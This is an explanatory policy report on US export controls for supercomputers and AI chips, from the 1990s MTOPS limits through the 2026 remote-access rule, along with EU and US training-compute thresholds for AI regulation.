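These checks could confirm that a computer was where it should be, but not what it was doing. Experts would have had to study the computer's records to find that out, which GAO considered costly and intrusive. China allowed no checks until it reached an agreement with the United States in 1998. By January 2002, the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

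The cases show that weapons organisations obtained American computers, but not how much their weapons improved. The Energy Department's 1998 study covered only potential benefits, but *High Performance Computers*, from the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, judged that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work.

### The dispute over the evidence

GAO criticised the Stanford study because the researchers had not supported their view of which computers were uncontrollable with enough data. They argued that preventing leaks had become too expensive but did not calculate the cost. They also suggested that a model became hard to track after between 200 and several thousand sales, a range too wide to settle many cases.

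Second, the study covered American military uses of computers but did not assess how countries of concern could use them, although its sponsors had asked for this. Its principal author blamed a lack of government data, which also hampered the 1998 follow-up study. The administration relaxed the controls without making its own assessment of the threat.

GAO then looked at who could supply tier 3 countries if American companies did not. Only three Japanese companies competed with American manufacturers worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries. A German company had made several such sales. China, India and Russia built their own machines, but these generally reached only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but American officials could not confirm this. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS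 from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

The Commerce Department answered that GAO was using an outdated Cold War test. It argued that the test in a global market should be whether a computer was available anywhere, from American companies and their dealers as well as from foreign competitors. GAO pointed out that the department itself had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls had to be set above the level of foreign availability.

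GAO's evidence is stronger on foreign suppliers, but some of it supports the department's position on leaks. GAO found that exporters' records of resales were incomplete. One company named a single dealer even though it used several, and some of those dealers sold to customers the company could not identify. The United States could therefore lose track of its computers even though it dominated the market.

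The Defense Department said the Stanford study had been only one of many sources. GAO reviewed the four sources that officials identified and found that the study was the only one they had cited consistently to support the decision.

### Why the limit kept rising

After 1996 the administration raised the civilian limit for tier 3 countries five times in six years:

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
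|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 2.9 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 27 |

The limit rose mainly because of the speed of mass-market processors. In August 2000 the fastest was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS model that autumn. A computer with four of the new processors would reach about 24,000 MTOPS. The administration also expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so it set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The increase to 190,000 in 2002 had a similar purpose and freed a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors from the controls.

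If the 1996 civilian limit had stayed in place, export controls would eventually have covered office computers. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have exceeded that limit.

Manufacturers also lobbied for higher limits. The Council on Competitiveness, a business group, claimed in 1994 that American companies had lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls. China was still a small market in 2004, when it bought about 3% of American exports of computers and components, though the controls may have kept that share down.

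In 1990, Cray applied to sell a supercomputer to India. The deal collapsed in 1993, after India developed its own machine, which it then sold in competition with Cray. The industry called this a failure of licensing. Supporters of the controls replied that the delay had held back India's covert work on nuclear weapons. Both could be right, because export controls can slow a country's weapons work and also encourage it to build its own computer industry.

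### How clusters got around the limit

GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) identified clustering as the main problem. The export rules applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could order a hundred ordinary computers without a licence and connect them with commercial network equipment. The US government would have no record of the connection.

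Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, 2.5 times the August 2000 limit. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000 and warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". Linking computers into a cluster added only 10% to 30% to their cost. GAO published a photograph of such a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

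The president's two reports to Congress in 2000 described progress in clustering but did not mention that clusters had overtaken the new limits. GAO thought that mentioning this would have revealed that the control system was ineffective.

Clusters were less useful in practice than their ratings suggested. The most efficient commercial clusters performed about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. Some problems could not be split among many computers, so export limits on single machines could still matter for those problems. The administration agreed that such problems existed but did not identify them.

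Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory stressed that clusters were also harder to run than to build. Operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and long-term storage. Without a supplier's software, they had to do this by hand. American laboratories usually paid a supplier for such support, but GAO thought that China and India might manage without it because they had plenty of skilled, inexpensive labour.

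Software had been a bigger obstacle a few years earlier. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian specialists, described a parallel computer that Intel had built mostly from standard parts. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years researching how to manage the machine, and the hardware was "all but useless" without its system software. By 2000, according to Livermore, the basic software for joining computers into a cluster was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming skills.

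GAO collected 12 ideas for improving the controls, but most did not deal with clustering. Restricting network equipment would have addressed it directly, but many countries already made such equipment cheaply. Another idea was to attach monitoring devices to exported computers. Buyers could have tampered with these devices, and officials doubted that remote monitoring could reveal what a computer was used for.

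The Commerce and Defense Departments generally accepted GAO's findings on clusters and MTOPS. They rejected its call for a panel of experts, saying they were already studying the problem, but gave GAO no evidence of a comprehensive review. The Commerce Department eventually convened a panel in 2004, and it agreed to replace MTOPS.

### Adjusted peak performance

The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), took effect in April 2006. The United States had first agreed it with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. It counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more:

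APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors, in trillions of FLOP/s, and N is the combined peak speed of its other processors. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The limit for tier 3 countries was 0.75 WT, so a machine could reach 0.83 trillion FLOP/s with only vector processors, or 2.5 trillion with only other processors, before its seller needed a licence.

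The weights reflected a judgement about military value. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that vector machines performed better on some important applications. MTOPS had not distinguished these specialised computers from large collections of cheap processors. The bureau described the 0.3 weight as a rough approximation based on a range of applications.

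The formula was easy to apply. The office estimated that an upcoming dual-core Itanium processor would rate 0.0384 WT. A computer with nineteen of them would rate 0.73 WT and need no licence, while one with twenty would rate 0.77 WT and exceed the limit.

APP did not solve the clustering problem, because a buyer could still order two 19-processor computers and link them after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security largely accepted this. It chose a threshold of 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts on the TOP500 list showed how much computing power was already available abroad. The control now focused on specialised machines that a buyer could not easily copy with standard parts.

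GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the new limit of 0.75 WT removed the licence requirement for many computers the government had recently treated as sensitive. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed the export of 29 computers with extensive conditions, and all but one could now go to countries such as China without a licence. GAO could not establish why officials had preferred this limit to the others they considered.

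The two departments replied that they had compared TOP500 data with the Defense Department's own test results. The Defense Department added that listing every military use of computers below the new limit was impractical, although the law required the president's report to cover all of those uses.

APP also left out arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, the kind AI now uses most. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded it because counting it had overstated some computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. This suited a rule aimed at weapons simulation. But for an AI chip such as the H100, APP would count only the 64-bit peak and ignore the much higher speeds at 16 and 8 bits, so the rules for AI chips since 2022 have needed a different measure.

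## How exports of AI chips and computing time have been controlled since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Earlier controls had applied to whole computers, and buyers could get around them by linking small machines into large ones. The current controls apply mainly to individual chips and count the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. They have probably helped to keep China's share of the world's AI compute small, but they did not stop China from building the world's fastest supercomputer, which contains no GPUs.

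### Four reasons a sale may need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence solely because of what a chip can do, how the buyer will use it, who the buyer is, or whose technology went into making it.

| Reason | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | An Nvidia H100 for any buyer in China | A company can design a chip just below the limit |
| End use | An ordinary processor for a very large supercomputer in China | The seller may not know the use |
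| Named buyer | Equipment for a supercomputing centre on the restricted list | The buyer can order through another company |
| Foreign-made goods | A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American tools | Foreign factories and governments have to cooperate |

The control on foreign-made goods matters because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chip factories use such equipment. The bureau widened this authority in December 2024, as Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) recounts. It also began to control exports of high-bandwidth memory that month.

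Control by named buyer is the oldest of the four. The bureau's Entity List names organisations that need a licence for American goods, including many goods that other buyers in the same country can get freely. Sixteen of the Chinese organisations on it are supercomputing centres or companies and institutes that build supercomputers or design their chips:

| Listed | Organisations |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | National University of Defense Technology; national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin |
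| June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; two Chengdu Haiguang chip companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology |
| April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou |

The 2015 listing blocked Intel from supplying the processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. The National University of Defense Technology designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and completed the upgrade about two years later. In October 2022 the bureau applied a foreign direct product rule to 28 listed Chinese organisations, including these 16. Under this rule, a factory in Taiwan or South Korea would also need a licence to make advanced chips for them.

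### When a cluster is legally a supercomputer

The end-use control applies to supercomputers, which the export rules define as systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That space would hold 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high. An exporter that knows its goods will help to build or run such a machine in China needs a licence even for many ordinary processors and computers.

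When the rule came out in 2022, fewer than ten machines on the TOP500 had a 64-bit peak that high. A modest AI cluster now does. Dividing the two limits by the peak speeds that Nvidia and AMD publish gives the number of chips:

| Chip | 64-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | 32-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 157.3 | About 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 67 | About 1,490 |
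| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 75 | About 2,670 |

At 32 chips to a rack, 1,490 H100s would fill 47 racks, or about an eighth of the permitted space. They would draw around 2 megawatts before cooling. If xAI's Colossus were in China and all 200,000 of its chips were H100s, it would meet the definition more than 100 times over.

The definition has both a 64-bit and a 32-bit limit, so it covers a technology company's AI cluster as well as a weapons laboratory's machine. Nvidia left most of the 64-bit circuitry out of the B300 to make room for AI arithmetic. A buyer would therefore need 80,000 of these chips to reach the 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops, but only a thirtieth as many to reach the 32-bit limit.

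The limit on space excludes few modern systems. A machine that fills all 400 racks needs to average only 250 trillion FLOP/s per rack to qualify, which is less than four H100s provide. The limit would exclude a system spread over several distant buildings, or one made of very slow processors.

### Total processing performance and performance density

Under the chip control of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it reached 4,800 on a measure of speed multiplied by bit length and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept the full AI speed of the originals but had links running at 400 GB/s, so Nvidia could sell them in China without a licence.

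In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on link speed and defined the measure of speed more precisely. Total processing performance (TPP) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually count both operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. The bureau uses the precision that gives the highest result and ignores any gain from skipping zeros.

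Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 specs*, a guide from a cloud vendor, gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the speed halves and the bit length doubles, so the result is the same. At 64 bits it would be only 67 × 64 = 4,288, and the H100 would fall below the 4,800 limit. MTOPS, the measure of the 1990s, counted a 16-bit operation as half of a 64-bit one, and adjusted peak performance, in use since 2006, did not count 16-bit operations at all. TPP counts each as a quarter of a 64-bit operation, but AI chips perform so many more of them that low-precision speed determines a chip's TPP.

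The second measure of 2023 is meant to stop buyers from assembling a powerful system out of many small chips:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip with modern, finely made transistors. A data-centre chip faces the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be about 19.4, so it would need a licence. The bureau had learned from the clusters of 2000, which had made a limit on single machines ineffective.

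A less strict category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, narrowly missing both sets of thresholds.

A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100. But the H20 can read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350 GB/s, so it could still be good for inference even though it was poor for training. The formula did not account for memory, so the government had to deal with the H20 separately.

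### From the AI Diffusion Rule to sales of the H200

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions for allies and approved companies. It also added an export control on the unpublished weights of the most advanced models.

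Approved American and allied cloud companies could have built data centres in most of the world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, they could have placed no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries, and less than 7% in any one country not on the list. Companies from other countries, except restricted ones, could have applied to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027. If these were H100s, the total would be about 5 billion TPP.

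The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025), which represents American chipmakers, objected that the government had not formally consulted the industry and called the approach "poorly calibrated, uninformed by accurate data". It also rejected the bureau's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected. The association's members would have lost sales under the rule, but some partner governments protested too. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

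Policy on direct sales to China changed several times in the following months:

- In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.
- In the summer it agreed to license the H20 after all, and in August it arranged to receive 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.
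- In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government.

The bureau put the December decision into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences, but the rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the exporter meets certain conditions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). One condition limits a product's sales to China to half its sales to American customers.

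| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The bureau named the H200 and MI325X as examples, and the TPP limit is less than 1% above the MI325X's TPP. Officials appear to have started from products they were willing to release, as in 2000, when the limit for whole computers was just above the machines due in shops the following year. This time they also counted memory bandwidth. The rule came nine months after the government stopped exports of the H20, and it allows chips with almost seven times the H20's TPP.

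The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule also left the status of some older requirements unclear, including one on Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that a company needs a licence for advanced chips if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement might have let such companies buy Nvidia's newest chips without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed.

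### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 chip could therefore rent access to one in Malaysia.

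Megaspeed, a Singapore company, equipped data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Renting out the chips in Malaysia was legal, but sending them on to China required a licence.

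The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) throughout where the bureau's earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", a change required by Executive Order 14434. The term has no technical meaning here, and an "SI semiconductor" is the same product as an AI chip.

A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The data centre can be anywhere, but the rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It does not clearly cover a Chinese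 company that uses a data centre in the United States, because the chips there were never exported.

A significant volume is more than 12 million TPP. Dividing by 15,832 gives about 758 H100s. At 16 bits these have a combined peak of 750 petaFLOP/s, and the uses described earlier compare with the limit as follows:

| Use | H100s | TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing video from one wide-area camera | 128 | 2.0 million | 17% |
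| Training DINOv3 in ten days | 256 | 4.1 million | 34% |
| Language model for 10,000 analysts | 175–700 | 2.8–11.1 million | 23–92% |
| Training GPT-6 Astra in about 137 days | 200,000 | 3.2 billion | 26,400% |

The limit is strict for frontier training but much looser for models that are already useful. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% of its peak, would need about 99 years to perform as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training took. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800 hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1, and 758 H800s would provide those hours in about five months. Much of the military and scientific work in the table would fit under the limit, although other export rules restrict sales and services to military users.

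Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the bureau tried to stop customers from splitting their orders. Data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Without this provision, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten neighbouring buildings and rent all 7,000 to the same Chinese developer.

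A developer might still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be enough for inference or many small experiments, since these jobs do not have to exchange data. A single large training run is harder to divide, and the links that would make it efficient could also bring the sites under the combined limit. The rule is therefore better suited to restricting frontier training than large-scale inference.

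The licence requirement also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later opens them to Chinese companies above the limit, the owner or operator needs a licence. Many export controls exempt foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports.

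The bureau made one exception based on use, which is that commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next, do not count towards the requirement. It argued that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception spares a large ordinary business, but recommenders run on the same GPUs as language models. If a data centre rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese shopping site, a regulator would have to rely on the customer's word or the operator's records to know whether the chips rank products or train a chatbot overnight, because the number of chips could be the same in both cases.

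The second main part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt for their own data centres if the exporter reports the transactions. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Malaysia can thus receive chips more easily than a local competitor, but the limit on Chinese customers applies to both.

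The bureau has also threatened import restrictions or tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives Singapore and Malaysia a reason to watch their own data centres, few of which American officials could inspect themselves.

The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had required manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip unless they had evidence to the contrary. There was good reason for this requirement, since in 2024 analysts had found a TSMC-made part inside an AI processor from Huawei, which is on the Entity List. The November 2026 rule gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome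 the presumption.

The rule has had a mixed reception. Morrison Foerster, whose clients include companies the rule affects, describes some of the bureau's statements about the legality of past rentals as "contestable". Operators may have broken the law before November 2026 if the bureau is right, but not if the advice of 2009 and 2014 still covered them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. TechSpot reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as evidence that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, now has to enforce the rule.

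### LineShine and what its ranking measures

LineShine is the most visible failure of the controls, at least as a way of denying China fast computers. In June 2026 it became the first Chinese machine to lead the TOP500 since 2017, reaching 2.198 exaflops on the 64-bit HPL test, more than 20% ahead of El Capitan (TOP500, 2026). It kept first place in November. Its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops is about 27 times the 100-petaflop limit in the legal definition.

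The machine is in the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which the bureau had put on the Entity List in April 2021. Dongarra (2026), a computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500, reported that hardware development began in 2023, several months after the supercomputer rule took effect. Despite both restrictions, the builders obtained or produced everything they needed.

LineShine uses no GPUs. It has 45,360 processors with 304 cores each, for a total of 13,789,440 cores. Each processor has a 64-bit peak of about 60 trillion FLOP/s, close to the 67 trillion of an H100. The processors use the instruction set of the British company Arm, but their design, the interconnect and the operating system are Chinese.

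Nobody outside the project has established who made the processors. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* names SMIC as the obvious candidate, because the controls block access to TSMC's factories and the most advanced lithography. If SMIC used American equipment, US law would probably cover the chips, but the United States has no practical way to block a delivery between Chinese organisations.

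Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese supercomputer that led the TOP500 list in 2016 and 2017, already used Chinese many-core processors instead of GPUs. The controls that began in 2022 may therefore have strengthened an earlier choice by Chinese engineers rather than forced China to do without GPUs.

LineShine is less impressive at the lower precision that AI uses. It came fourth on the HPL-MxP test, which measures this, with 7.92 exaflops, or 3.6 times its HPL speed. El Capitan was about nine times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL. At its HPL-MxP speed, LineShine would need almost four years to perform as many operations as were used to train GPT-6 Astra.

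LineShine is also small beside the world's AI clusters. Its HPL-MxP result equals the combined 16-bit peak of 8,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so LineShine would add about 0.5% to that total. Even if H100s reached only half their peak on the test, it would add about 1%.

The 64-bit ranking is therefore weak evidence of how much AI a country can train or run. It is better evidence of engineering ability, since connecting 45,000 processors and keeping them working on one problem takes skills that an AI cluster also requires. But first place does not show whether China can produce low-precision chips and high-bandwidth memory in the millions.

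The number of systems on the list is even less informative, because Chinese operators do not have to submit their machines and may have withheld some. Xinhua reported that China ranked only seventh by that count in November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other large system.

### China's supply of AI chips

The evidence on AI chips is more favourable to the controls. By Epoch AI's figures, China's share of the world's AI chips is nearly twice its share of their computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. One would expect this from rules that block the fastest products, although Chinese buyers might have bought some cheaper domestic chips anyway.

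Smuggling has made up part of the shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. The research firm SemiAnalysis has since estimated that restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary. This would be about 1.2 million chips at 1.25 kilowatts per H100, which Sastry and colleagues' figures imply. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the figure in H100-equivalents could be higher.

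The two estimates may cover different periods, and both depend on inferences about a secret trade. If either is roughly right, smuggled chips are a substantial part of China's supply, and official export figures alone greatly understate how many chips Chinese developers have. Export controls can still have some effect despite large-scale smuggling, because smugglers charge more, deliver less reliably and cannot offer the manufacturer's support.

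A chip in a Malaysian data centre counts as Malaysian in data on location, even if a company in Beijing rents it. Before November 2026, China therefore used a larger share of computing power than it owned or hosted. No public source measures the difference well.

The remote-access rule has already had some commercial effect. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This count, made less than three weeks after the rule, is too early to show how much computing power Chinese developers have lost. Some may obtain licences, and others may move to smaller or unlinked sites. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad. The rule's main limit would discourage this if large-scale inference abroad needs more than 758 H100s at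 one site, but inference is easy to divide among sites.

China's most important long-term alternative is domestic production. SMIC is growing fast, but its share of contract chipmaking is still small and most of its output is ordinary chips. High-bandwidth memory may be the tighter limit, since even a good Chinese processor needs it and South Korean and American companies dominate that market.

Chinese models have done better than the supply of chips might suggest. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and came out about four months after o1 was first previewed. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the leading American ones, although the United States had several times as much AI compute as China.

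However, R1 is weak evidence that the current controls fail. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell in China until October 2023, so the company benefited from a gap in the first version of the controls. Its work also shows that good engineers who use chips efficiently can train an important model with 2,048 of them, about 0.1% of the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

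### Arguments over the controls

Supporters of the controls can cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who named the ban on advanced chips as his company's main problem and had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. With fewer chips, a company can run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and train its largest models less often. A lag of a few months in published models may hide a larger gap in how many people can use them and how long AI agents can work.

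Controls that cause a delay of only a year or two could still be useful if AI gives an early advantage in cyber operations or military planning. The bureau cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation as reasons for the remote-access rule. The government has not published evidence that measures the delay in any of these areas.

The main objection to the restrictions is that they help fund Chinese replacements for American chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic supplier, and the revenue helps that supplier improve. The same argument was made after Cray's failed sale to India in the 1990s. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, likewise argued to President Trump that American companies competing abroad would hold back their Chinese rivals. Nvidia would also have earned billions from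 the sales.

China's policy weakens this objection. In 2015, seven years before the restrictions on AI chips, its government set targets for making more of its chips domestically, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 even when the United States allowed them. Chinese industry would probably have received large subsidies even without the controls. The controls have still made domestic suppliers more attractive to private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them.

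Frequent rule changes have had their own drawbacks. The United States forbade sales of the H20 in April, licensed them in the summer and approved a chip almost seven times as powerful in December. This gave buyers a reason to invest in alternatives, but also time to stock up on American chips. Companies in Brazil and Southeast Asia faced a worldwide rule that never took effect, then 18 months of uncertainty, then a new licence requirement. Some may now look for suppliers in countries whose export rules change less often.

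The controls also affect military and scientific uses differently. They make it hard to assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced GPUs, which matters most for frontier language models. A scientific supercomputer like LineShine needs fewer processors and can use Chinese ones. The small drone vision model described earlier needs about 10 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or a TPP of 80, one-sixtieth of the main limit for a chip. Factory cameras and delivery robots use chips of that speed, and no government has found a way to deny them to armies without also denying them to civilians.

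## Training-compute thresholds in civilian law, and their exemptions for defence and research

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It determines which developers have to test their models, report accidents or publish safety plans. It does not stop anyone from training a model, whereas export controls restrict what hardware a buyer can get. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. All three laws cover general-purpose AI, so specialised scientific models fall outside them. A purely military or research model can also stay outside the European rules, whatever its size.

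### How to calculate training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. For a standard language model, the first estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradients takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count. The hardware estimate is:

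training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training took 2.8 million H800-hours, which gives 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two estimates match if the chips averaged 33% of their 16-bit peak. Both estimates put V3 well below both thresholds.

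The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets its limit at 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, these chips perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. A Chinese company that rented the full amount permitted would need about 385 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

Training at 8 bits could halve that time, because the thresholds count every operation equally, whatever its precision. TPP gives an 8-bit operation an eighth of the weight of a 64-bit one.

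A developer also has to know which computation counts towards the threshold. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. The EU counts those stages too, and a recital (an explanatory passage) of its AI Act adds the generation of synthetic training data. Experiments that don't contribute to a released model mostly don't count, although they can use more compute than the final run, as they did for the vision model DINOv3.

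### The thresholds and their duties

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*, official text as of July 2026). Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this figure as an initial threshold that legislators set to capture the most advanced models.

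California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a higher compute threshold and also classifies developers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two thresholds.

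| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 floating-point operations | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California |
| Duties start | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Nearly the same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers every two years |
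| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
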